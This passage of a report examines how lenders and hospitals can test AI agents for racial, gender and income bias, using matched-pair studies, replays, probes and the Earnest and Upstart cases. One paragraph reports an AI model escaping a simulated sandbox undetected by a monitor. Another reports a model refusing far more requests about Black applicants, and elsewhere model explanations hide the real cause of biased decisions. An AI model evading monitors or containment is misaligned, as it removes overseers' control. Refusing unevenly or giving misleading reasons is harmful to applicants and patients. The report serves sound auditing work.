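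Suppose a tester runs 200 matched pairs made from the taxi driver's application and similar files. The logs show that the agent looked up the rule on undeclared cash for 30 of the Black-named copies and 10 of the White-named ones. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, so the logs are good evidence that the agent handled the two groups differently, even if every final decision matched. But they can't show how much the rule affected the decisions.

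Replaying the case can. The tester reruns an application with one input changed and everything else fixed, including the documents saved in the log. These invented approval rates come from many replays of one file:

| | Rules found for Greg Walsh | Rules found for Jamal Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Name on file: Greg Walsh | 90% | 76% |
| Name on file: Jamal Washington | 86% | 70% |

In normal use, Greg Walsh would get the top-left result and Jamal Washington the bottom-right, a gap of 20 points. Changing only the name lowers approvals by 4 to 6 points, while changing only the rules lowers them by 14 to 16. Most of the bias therefore comes from the search, so telling the agent to ignore race when it decides would remove little of it. The agent's explanation couldn't have revealed this, because the agent never saw the rules it would have found when searching for the other applicant.

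This kind of replay requires the same model version and a way to feed saved responses back to the agent. An outsider who can only submit applications can still change the name, but can't test the search and the decision separately. Replays show that a change caused a difference in that case, provided the tester repeats them often enough to rule out random variation.

A replay can also test the explanations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests that make one controlled change and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning why its behaviour changed. The lender could do this with its matched files by counting how many flipped decisions have an explanation that cites the name.

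A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the applicant's apparent race, from the model's internal activations. Suppose a probe trained on some loan files identifies the race suggested by the name in 95% of new files. That shows the information is present inside the model, but the model may not use it. The model has to represent the name anyway to copy it into the memo. The probe may also have learned something incidental, such as the length of the names, so the tester should try it on names that weren't in its training data.

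Showing that the model uses the information requires altering its activations and checking whether its decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did. Probing and altering activations both require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model usually lacks. A probe that finds nothing doesn't rule out bias, since the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

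Logs and replays are therefore the practical choice for most banks and hospitals. They are better at detecting bias than deliberate evasion. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was tested without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. A loan agent that treats names differently usually isn't trying to hide anything, and the tester can compare its log with that of a matched copy.

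### Reasons for applicants and clinicians

All this affects what a lender can honestly tell someone it has refused. In another pair from Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to cover legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B refused the version with grammatical errors, giving the low credit score as its reason. It approved the version in correct English, although it noted the same score. A refusal letter based on the first explanation would be accurate about the score, but the applicant might spend a year trying to raise it when better grammar might have been enough. Where the law requires a lender to explain a refusal, this explanation could also cause legal trouble.

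A reason that is equally true of both copies of an application can't explain why they got different answers. Before the lender puts the agent's reasons in letters, it should test them by replaying a sample of refusals twice, with a different change each time. Suppose the agent's stated reason for refusing the taxi driver was that debt payments were 50% of income. The tester first lowers the payments to 40% and sees whether the agent approves the application, then restores the debts and changes only the name. If lowering the payments never changes the decision, debt probably wasn't the reason. If changing the name does, debt isn't the whole reason, and the lender has a case of bias to investigate.

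A nurse who uses the emergency agent has a similar problem. Suppose the agent gives a patient with chest pain a level 3 and cites normal vital signs. The vital signs may well be normal, but the nurse can't see that the agent would have given the same patient a level 2 under another name. A more persuasive explanation could do harm by making the nurse less likely to change the level. The hospital could show the nurse which records the agent read and where matched tests have found it unreliable. It could also describe the explanation as an argument for level 3 instead of an account of how the agent chose it.

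## What tests of lending systems have found

Researchers have mostly tested lending systems by comparing their decisions, because an agent's explanation can leave out the bias. The experiments with language models use simulated lending decisions. A legal settlement and a three-year monitoring agreement give more direct evidence about models that lenders have used.

### The 2024 mortgage experiment

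In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six copies of each, one for every combination of two stated races (Black and White) and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, received a short list of facts about each loan, recommended approval or refusal, and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

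The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same file, and the interest rates it recommended for them were 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap would cost the Black borrower about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

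To give a sense of scale, the researchers converted the gaps into credit-score points:

credit-score equivalent = (effect of race / effect of one standard deviation in credit score) × 61.

The credit scores have a standard deviation of 61 points. The result is 0.352/0.689 × 61, or about 31 points, for interest rates and 0.085/0.043 × 61, or about 121 points, for approvals. The average across the models tested was about 24 points for rates and 52 for approvals.

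The 121-point figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. It is large partly because credit scores had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals. A one-standard-deviation increase in credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points across both races, but by only 1.9 among White applicants. Using the White figure instead raises the estimate to 273 points, far more than the 150-point range of credit scores the researchers tested. The same change has little effect on the interest-rate estimate, which becomes 34 points, so that estimate is safer to quote.

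All eight models in the study proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval decisions varied. The smaller Llama 3 model approved every applicant, and two others showed no clear gap against Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Its refusals often cited the file's mention of race. When it answered, its approval gap was 9.8 percentage points. A tester who discarded the refusals would miss the difference in how often it answered.

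Stating an applicant's race probably exaggerates the gap a lender would see. When the researchers signaled race through names instead, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 0.10. When they used cities, applicants from the city with the largest Black share of the population in their state got rates 0.06 points higher than those from the city with the smallest, with no clear difference in approvals. The approval gap from names is about the size of the one that remains in real mortgage lending after accounting for applicants' recorded risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* found that recorded risk explains most of the racial difference in refusals and leaves 1 to 2 points, some of which reflects risks missing from the data.

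Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. A lender shouldn't rely on either instruction, because Karvonen and Marks later found in tests of hiring decisions that similar instructions worked in simple prompts but failed in realistic ones.

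A further test used 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' true credit scores and races. When the prompt left out race, the model's rates for Black and White borrowers with similar risk were about the same. When the prompt included race, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 points higher after adjustment for risk. The researchers conclude that the extra charge wouldn't maximise profit, since Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. The evidence for that similarity is weak, because the plausible range for the racial difference runs from 7 points lower to 9 points higher, which is wide given that about 10% of borrowers fell behind.

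### Personas and steering in open models

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five models that a bank can download and run itself. They generated 197 invented applicants from the averages and correlations in a sample of real 2019 mortgage applications. Each model proposed an interest rate for a Black version and a White version of every applicant, with its settings fixed so that the same input always produced the same output.

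The table gives the average gap in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black applicants. The fuller file added income, loan amount, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. For the last column, the researchers replaced race with a university, either the historically Black Howard University or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

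| Model | Credit score and race | Fuller file and race | Fuller file and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R favoured Black applicants by almost a percentage point when it had only a credit score, but charged them more when it had the fuller file. With only a credit score, Mistral quoted higher rates to Black applicants with poor scores but was also more confident about approving them.

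Cook and Kazinnik compare their results with a study of real 2020 mortgages, in which minority borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more before adjustment for risk and 6.5 more after it. Four of the five models showed a gap above 6.5 points with the fuller file and stated race, and three did with the university. (Cook and Kazinnik write that those three exceeded 13.1, but in their table only the larger Llama model did.) The comparison also depends on the benchmark. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found almost no difference in cost between minority and otherwise identical White borrowers, but found a difference in access to loans, even within the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

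One line about the agent's role can also change the result. The researchers told the models to act as a White, Black or Latino loan officer. Given only a credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when acting as a White officer, and 37 basis points less when acting as a Black officer. With the fuller file, the gap was 14 basis points for the White officer and 7 for the Black officer, and both gaps were close to zero when the file gave a university instead of race. Command R's results were much less stable. If the labels in the paper's appendix are right, with the fuller file and stated race it charged White applicants at least 80 basis points more under every persona, although it had charged Black applicants more without one.

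Cook and Kazinnik argue that telling a model to be unbiased may hide the bias without removing it, and they tried to change the model's internal state instead. Like Karvonen and Marks, they found a direction for race by comparing activations. Their activations came from pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "White". They added a multiple of this direction, called a control vector, to the activations while the model processed an application.

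This reduced the average gap by about a third across models and prompts. It worked best for Mistral when the model had the fuller file and race was stated. There, the gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9, and the number of applicants with any gap fell from 52 to 19. The gaps never disappeared entirely, and in one case the average gap shrank while the number of affected applicants rose from 58 to 72.

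A bank would have trouble using this method as it stands. Cook and Kazinnik adjusted only the Black applications or only the White ones, whichever brought the two closer together. A lender that did the same would have to know each applicant's race and process one group differently, which looks very much like disparate treatment. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used avoids this because it applies the same formula to everyone. Cook and Kazinnik also chose the strength of each adjustment by what worked best on these invented applicants, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

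### Newer models

The gap against Black applicants has shrunk or reversed in later tests. Arcuschin and colleagues found two models that favoured minority loan applicants without mentioning it, and none that favoured White applicants. AgentFairBench found no consistent ranking of groups in lending, though that test was small.

Newer models may still have a gap in interest rates, because Arcuschin and colleagues tested only yes-or-no decisions. In the 2024 experiment, even the model that approved everybody charged Black applicants more. Bowen and colleagues still report GPT-4 Turbo as the main model in their January 2026 slides. Rerunning the 2024 experiment on current models would be cheap and would help show whether the gap remains.

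The later lending tests also gave the models no records to search and no tools to call, so they did not cover most of the loan agent's steps.

### Whether a simple test tells a bank anything

Both teams accept that their simulations are limited because banks don't give raw loan files to a chatbot and follow its recommendations. A lender's policy limits, scoring model or underwriter could remove a gap that the language model would produce by itself.

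Cook and Kazinnik reply that if large gaps appear in a simple set-up, they could easily appear in a more sophisticated one and be harder to detect. They add that a model's summary or risk flag can sway the person making the decision.

Their own results offer only limited support for the first part of this reply. Adding financial details narrowed the gap for three of the models, reversing its direction for one of those three, and widened it for the other two. A simple test therefore can't predict the size of the gap in a complex system, or even which group it will favour.

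Small gaps need much larger tests to detect. Suppose matched copies get different decisions in 10% of pairs and the approval gap is 8.5 points, as in the experiment that stated race. By the formula for the smallest detectable difference, about 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If decisions differ in 4% of pairs and the gap is 1.3 points, as with names, the same chance requires about 1,850 pairs.

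The 8.5-point figure is not a reliable forecast for any particular bank's system. But a bank whose language model shows a gap in a simple test has good reason to run a larger test on the complete agent.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending models and other practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The models scored applicants and weren't language models. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the settlement took the place of a lawsuit.

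The office's central allegation in the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, is that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its student loan refinancing model gave weight to the average default rate at the applicant's school. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

The office also alleges that bias passed into a model through past decisions used as labels. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the refinancing model with little written guidance, for example to give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The office says Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions.

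Until June 2023, Earnest used another rule to automatically refuse applicants who didn't have at least a green card, which grants permanent residence in the United States. It applied this rule before assessing whether the applicant could repay.

A test that changed only the names on matched applications would have missed the school and immigration rules, because both copies would list the same school and immigration status. To find the school rule, a tester could compare approval rates and loan terms by race, then rerun the model without the school's default rate. A tester could find the immigration rule without statistics by listing every rule that triggers an automatic refusal.

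Staff chose the reasons for refusal letters from a menu that sometimes lacked some of the educational factors in the model. The office alleges that when the real reason was missing, they picked another. In other cases the model produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the applicant had been refused without being able to see how the model had reached its result.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. The allegations don't include the size of the racial gaps, so the case is better evidence of what a lender can overlook than of how much harm resulted.

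### Monitoring Upstart's model

Upstart let outsiders examine its model in far more detail. In 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that the company's use of data about borrowers' schools could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this, but joined the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, in appointing the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

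Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping schools by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that schools where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group had the same average as other schools.

Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart Network's lending model, first looked for inputs that worked mainly as proxies for a protected attribute. It found no evidence of such proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of its four public reports. The method examined inputs one at a time, so it could have missed proxies that the model creates internally by combining inputs.

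The monitor nevertheless found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the cutoff it had chosen as a stricter version of the four-fifths screen. Under its rules, this called for a search for a fairer model. A lender that checked only for proxies would have missed this gap in approvals. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also had somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps fell below the monitor's threshold for further investigation.

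### The search for a fairer model

Under US law, a practice with a disparate impact can be illegal even if it serves a real business need, provided that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. Relman Colfax's 2022 report on the monitorship describes how the monitor looked for one:

1. Software tried many combinations of the model's existing inputs, leaving some out each time.
2. It retrained the model with different training settings, called hyperparameters.
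3. For each new version, the monitor measured accuracy and the gaps between groups.
4. It ruled out versions that were meaningfully less accurate, or that created or worsened a substantial gap for another group.

The search found an alternative model that would have reduced the approval gap for Black applicants, and the monitor considered it likely to be viable. Upstart had already replaced the original model by then, so the monitor recommended using the same method on later models. The monitor had not checked whether the alternative predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others.

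The training data included only people whom Upstart had approved and who had taken the loan, so the search had no data on refused applicants, a common limitation.

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the two never agreed on how accurate an alternative model has to be. Suppose the existing model scores 0.780 for accuracy, and its score would vary between 0.770 and 0.790 from one sample of loans to another. The monitor would accept an alternative that scores 0.774, because that is within the existing model's range. Upstart would compare the two models on the same loans. A difficult sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less, perhaps from 0.004 to 0.008. By that measure, the alternative is clearly less accurate.

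Upstart's comparison is the better way to detect a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters. The monitor is concerned that developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer version will usually score a little lower. A lender that rejects any alternative with a measurable loss can search for fairer models after every update and rarely adopt one. Alcarva's credit-scoring study also found some loss from every correction tested.

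Upstart argues that it has less room than a bank to compromise on accuracy, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to it. Its measure of accuracy combines the risk of default with the chance of early repayment, since both affect the cash an investor receives. When the monitor considered only default predictions, a potential alternative model was almost indistinguishable from the existing one.

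Some other lenders decide in advance how large a drop in performance they will accept. For example, they may accept a model whose performance falls by up to 5% after development, and apply the same limit to a fairer alternative. Before searching for alternatives, a lender could also state the limit in money, as the largest loss per loan it would accept. This would make it harder to reject a fairer model over a difference that the lender ignores elsewhere.

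## What tests of clinical systems have found

A tester has to find out whether a clinical agent's answer changes with the patient's group, and then whether it should. A lender has no good reason to treat two identical applications differently because of the applicant's name, but in medicine a changed answer can be the right one. For example, a doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with severe pain low in the abdomen has to consider a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people with African ancestry. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because they have nowhere else to recover.

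### When a demographic difference is clinically justified

A group's higher rate of a disease doesn't by itself justify rating each member as higher risk. Wang and colleagues asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, and told them that all other conditions were equal. When both children had the same risk factor, such as a poor diet, the models picked the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the models also picked a Black child over a White one in most of the topics tested. Both answers match US statistics on who becomes obese.

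The models may still be wrong. Suppose 40% of children with poor diets become obese and 10% of other children do, whatever their families earn. If 30% of low-income children and 10% of high-income children have poor diets, the obesity rates are 19% and 13%. But a low-income child and a high-income child with the same diet have the same risk. Income is useful only if it adds information about the child that isn't elsewhere in the file. It often does, because real files leave a lot out, but in this question the models were told to assume that it doesn't.

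An accurate statistic can also lead to a harmful decision. An agent might correctly learn that heart attacks are rarer in young women than in young men, and so rate young women's chest pain as less urgent. This would delay care for some of the patients in most danger. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research showing that, among people under 50 admitted with heart attacks, women died in hospital at more than twice the rate of men.

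Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that the Emergency Severity Index has no separate rules for different demographic groups. They therefore treat any change in urgency as evidence of bias, which is a reasonable default for triage. They accept, however, that sex in particular can sometimes justify a different decision.

### The largest test of emergency decisions

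In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. The models decided how urgent each case was, which tests the patient needed, whether to admit the patient and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. Each case had one version with no demographic details and 23 versions that added a label such as Black, unhoused, high-income or transgender.

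The final study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. It tested models on 1,000 cases, half of them real, with 32 versions of each, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated, according to a summary in Tzortzatou Nanopoulou's *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). At that rate, if 10% of patients needed an assessment, the models would have recommended one for 60% to 70%.

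The 2024 preprint gives effects for particular models, relative to the version without labels:

| Decision | Model | Patient's label | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Unhoused | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Transgender man | +40.6% |
| Mental health assessment | Qwen 2 72B | Bisexual | +36.4% |
| Mental health assessment | Phi 3.5 mini | Arab | −8.2% |
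| Level of care, up to intensive care | Phi 3.5 mini | Unhoused | +13.6% |
| Further tests, up to CT or MRI scans | Qwen 2 72B | High-income | +7.4% |
| Urgency | Gemma 2 9B | Unhoused | +3.0% |
| Urgency | Llama 3.1 70B | Black or Native American | +2.7% |

These percentages probably understate some of the gaps. For GPT-4o, the preprint also gives what appears to be a difference of 0.840 in average score between unhoused and unlabelled patients. If that difference is a 73.3% increase, the average score for unlabelled patients was 1.15, which is impossible if "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1. If they counted as 1 and 2, GPT-4o recommended an assessment for about 15% of unlabelled patients and 99% of unhoused ones. But the same calculation for transgender men gives a different average for unlabelled patients, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

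The evidence on urgency is much weaker. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences, and with all the models combined, the affected groups' scores rose by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preprint used an ordinary 5% significance threshold, which could produce about 41 false alarms across 23 labels, nine models and four questions. The largest differences in mental health referrals are too big to be false alarms of this kind.

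Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. A mental health assessment could help a homeless patient, or it could lead staff to blame a physical symptom on mental illness. Rating Black patients as more urgent is the reverse of what researchers have found among human triage staff. The difference by income is the hardest to defend. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced scans and low-income patients got fewer, although income has little bearing on whether a scan would find anything.

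### Triage by race and sex together

Lee and colleagues first asked whether language models are any good at triage. They compared GPT-4o with conventional models on US hospital records and on Korean ones, where the conventional models had learned from a different hospital. The scores measure agreement with the recorded urgency level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | US records | Korean records |
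|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.348 | 0.339 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.408 | 0.113 |
| BioBERT (a small, older language model) with a neural network | 0.572 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.562 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o, shown 40 similar past cases | 0.654 | 0.667 |

The change of hospital affected GPT-4o less. Part of its lead over the first two methods comes from having more information, since they couldn't use the patient's complaint, which was recorded as free text. BioBERT could use it, and on the US records it chose the exact level about 68% of the time, the same as the best version of GPT-4o. On the Korean records, BioBERT's accuracy fell to 48%. Lee and colleagues report 72% for that version of GPT-4o, but the error rates they list for it imply 61%, which is still well above BioBERT's accuracy.

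They tested only the language models for bias, so the study can't show whether a hospital would get fairer decisions from a conventional model. For this part they used 190 real patients and made 12 copies of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. These are some of the average urgency levels, where a lower number means more urgent:

| Model | White men | Black women | Native Hawaiian women | Significant difference by race |
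|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.38 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.52 | 2.60 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.33 | 2.17 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.47 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.02 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.86 | 2.85 | No |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.84 | No |

GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women about two-thirds of a level more urgent than White men with the same symptoms. Testing combinations of race and sex mattered, because the model's overall gap between men and women was only about a tenth of a level. In Lee and colleagues' results, Gemini and o3-mini had no significant differences by race, sex or the two together, and White men came last in three of the seven models, once in a tie. These results don't support the paper's statements that every model showed significant bias and that White men came last in all of them.

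The largest gaps may also rest on fewer than the 190 patients the study describes. An average of 190 whole-number ratings has to be a whole number divided by 190. The averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini meet this condition. GPT-4o mini's 12 averages don't, but all are consistent with 65 patients, and the averages for each of the other three models are consistent with a number between 42 and 60. If the missing patients are those for whom a model gave unusable answers, the remaining patients may not be typical.

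Asking the models to reason step by step shrank most of the gaps, but results from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o still differed significantly by race. GPT-4o mini's averages with step-by-step reasoning are consistent with a sample of 129 patients rather than 65, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the different sample.

### Changing only the patient's gender

EQUITRIAGE is a much larger test, with 9,346 pairs of patient records that differed only in the patient's gender and name. Young and Matthews made the pairs from a Boston emergency department's records, adding invented first names and leaving out cases such as prostate complaints, where swapping the gender would make no sense. Five models then assigned each patient an urgency level.

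The middle columns below split the flip rate by direction, using the ratios that Young and Matthews report. The last column shows results after the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both copies.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Flip rate with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
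| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than chance, and all five models exceeded it. But once the identity is removed, the two copies in a pair are the same text, so the last column shows roughly how often each model flips at random. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, removing the patient's gender left the flip rate about the same or raised it, so most of their flips are probably random. The comparison isn't exact, because removing the patient's age may make some cases harder to judge.

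The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. Across more than 1,000 flips, DeepSeek rated the woman's copy less urgent more than twice as often as the man's, a gap that chance can't explain. Gemini also leaned against women, but less strongly. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral showed no clear lean, and Nemotron, which had by far the most flips, leaned very slightly against men.

The two biased models responded to different cues. When the researchers changed only the word for the patient's gender and kept the name, DeepSeek still disfavoured women, by a ratio of 1.57. Gemini showed bias only when the name changed too, so a test that swapped only the gender word would have missed it.

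The remedies also gave mixed results. Telling the models to ignore demographics barely changed DeepSeek's ratio, from 2.15 to 2.12, and roughly tripled the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. Removing the identity worked very well for Gemini, with only a small loss of agreement with the hospital's nurses. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped in the study by Lee and colleagues, made all five models agree less with the nurses. It cut DeepSeek's ratio to 1.35 but raised its flip rate to 57.5%. By the same calculation as in the table, women then fared worse in 33.0% of pairs and men in 24.5%, which widened the gap from 4.4 percentage points to about 8.5.

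### Pain, where the expected bias didn't appear

Pain is a likely place to find inherited bias because it has no objective marker and researchers have repeatedly found that US clinicians undertreat it in Black and Hispanic patients. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models rated pain from 0 to 10 and made opioid decisions for 56 cases, six written by the researchers with an AI model's help and 50 written by a clinician.

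No difference by race or sex in the 58,080 responses remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study, but six did after a weaker correction within a single model. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The differences in pain ratings were under 0.2 points. One configuration of DeepSeek offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often, which is large enough to matter, though more opioids aren't always better care. All six differences came from cases that stated the patient's race rather than only suggesting it through a name.

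The rate of high-dose opioid choices varied far more between models than between patients. One model chose the high dose for a White male patient in 6% of its responses, while another chose it for the same patient in 93%. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they chose the high dose. One ran in compressed form on the researchers' own computer, and the other ran on a commercial service. A hospital that tests one copy for bias can't assume the result applies to the other.

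A pilot version of the test would have missed any bias because it included the patient's own pain rating, which the models mostly copied. Two of the four models copied it every time. Test cases for the emergency agent must likewise require it to make a judgment.

Young and Matthews cite a study in which the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently by race and gender, and a later one in which GPT-4 and Gemini did not. They suspect that later training has removed the most direct form of the bias, at least from short tasks with tidy inputs. Real notes are less tidy, and Huang and colleagues found that a sentence casting doubt on the patient's account can reduce the treatment a model recommends. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit in which Jarrett and colleagues used patients' outcomes to judge changes in how models ordered the patients. A history of psychiatric illness,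 homelessness or drug use led models to reorder patients in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

### Results that change with the country, the specialty and the model

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases to three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. Most of the difference came from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a way of turning patients away, which they say reflects the economics of Chinese hospitals. A tester using only American cases and categories might not have looked for this difference.

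The same models recommended advanced scans equally often for every group, unlike the models that Omar and colleagues tested. Their diagnoses shifted with the patient's characteristics in 11 of the 19 cases, but in no consistent direction. In one case, the models ranked acid reflux, the correct diagnosis, higher for women and a blood clot in the lung higher for men. Liu and colleagues ran every version 25 times and counted each run as separate evidence, so some of these shifts may be specific to the 19 cases.

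Mental health referrals look more consistent across specialties. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of digestive illness. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for patients without a label, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, they would refer 29% of Black unhoused patients. The two studies share several researchers and most of their method, so this isn't fully independent support. The gastroenterology study also pooled its models, so one or two of them could account for much of the result.

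In the obesity study, the choice of model mattered more than its country of origin. ChatGPT answered "equal" in 64% of comparisons and never distinguished between Black and White children, while DeepSeek and Gemini never answered "equal" at all. The contrast between Western and Chinese models over urban and rural children is also less consistent than Wang and colleagues' summary suggests, since Qwen, a Chinese model, picked the rural child in all six topics.

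### Setting a clinical reference standard

To judge whether a changed answer is wrong, a study needs a standard from outside the model. These studies used very different ones:

| Study | What the researchers compared the answers with |
|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | The same case without labels; in the final study, also what was clinically indicated |
| Lee and colleagues | Nurses' ratings, expert-reviewed ratings and textbook answers, but only to measure accuracy |
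| Young and Matthews, gender | Nurses' ratings, and whether the hospital admitted the patient |
| Young and Matthews, pain | A clinical expert's answer, which was the same in all 50 cases |
| Liu and colleagues | Experts' ranked list of diagnoses |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | The same case without labels |
| Wang and colleagues | Obesity guidelines for general advice, but nothing for the comparisons between children |

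An unlabelled case is the weakest of these standards because, although it can show that a label changed the answer, the answer given without the label may itself be wrong.

Later events, such as hospital admission, are stronger evidence, but they can also miss bias. In EQUITRIAGE, among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency level, admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model disfavoured women in the matched pairs but looks fair by this measure. Admission also depends on decisions by hospital staff, so if they under-admit women, the comparison would not show it.

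A model can give the correct answer because of a stereotype. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the correct diagnosis was a panic attack. Qwen included it in its top three diagnoses for 98% of patients with little education, but only 31% of those with a degree. By the experts' list, Qwen did better for the less educated patients. But if it is simply more likely to diagnose anxiety in these patients, it will do worse for them when the cause is a heart attack. To detect this, testers need a second case with similar symptoms but a different correct diagnosis.

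Before running the emergency agent, a hospital could ask clinicians to rate the matched cases. Each clinician should see only one version of a case, so that nobody can guess what is being tested. If the average ratings differ between versions, the clinicians should have to give a medical reason, since otherwise their own prejudices become the standard. The set should also include cases where the answer should change, such as abdominal pain in a woman who might be pregnant. An agent that gives the same answer for her as for a man would get a perfect flip rate but could miss an emergency.

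### Simulated cases and harm to patients

None of these experiments with language models measured harm to patients, because the models answered written questions and nobody was treated based on their answers. Young and Matthews stress that EQUITRIAGE doesn't measure real triage, because a nurse also sees how patients look, breathe and walk. Lee and colleagues describe their work as an early stage, before any clinical trial. The next steps for Omar and colleagues include piloting models in hospitals to measure their effects, according to Mount Sinai's announcement of their study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

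Tests based on real records have the same limitation. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate the triage decisions in a large set of French hospital records. Swapping the patients' sex produced a consistent difference in its decisions, and the same method found a difference in US records. The paper cautions that this is a pattern in documents. Conclusions about bedside care would first require blind re-rating by clinicians, a chart review, or a check against outcomes.

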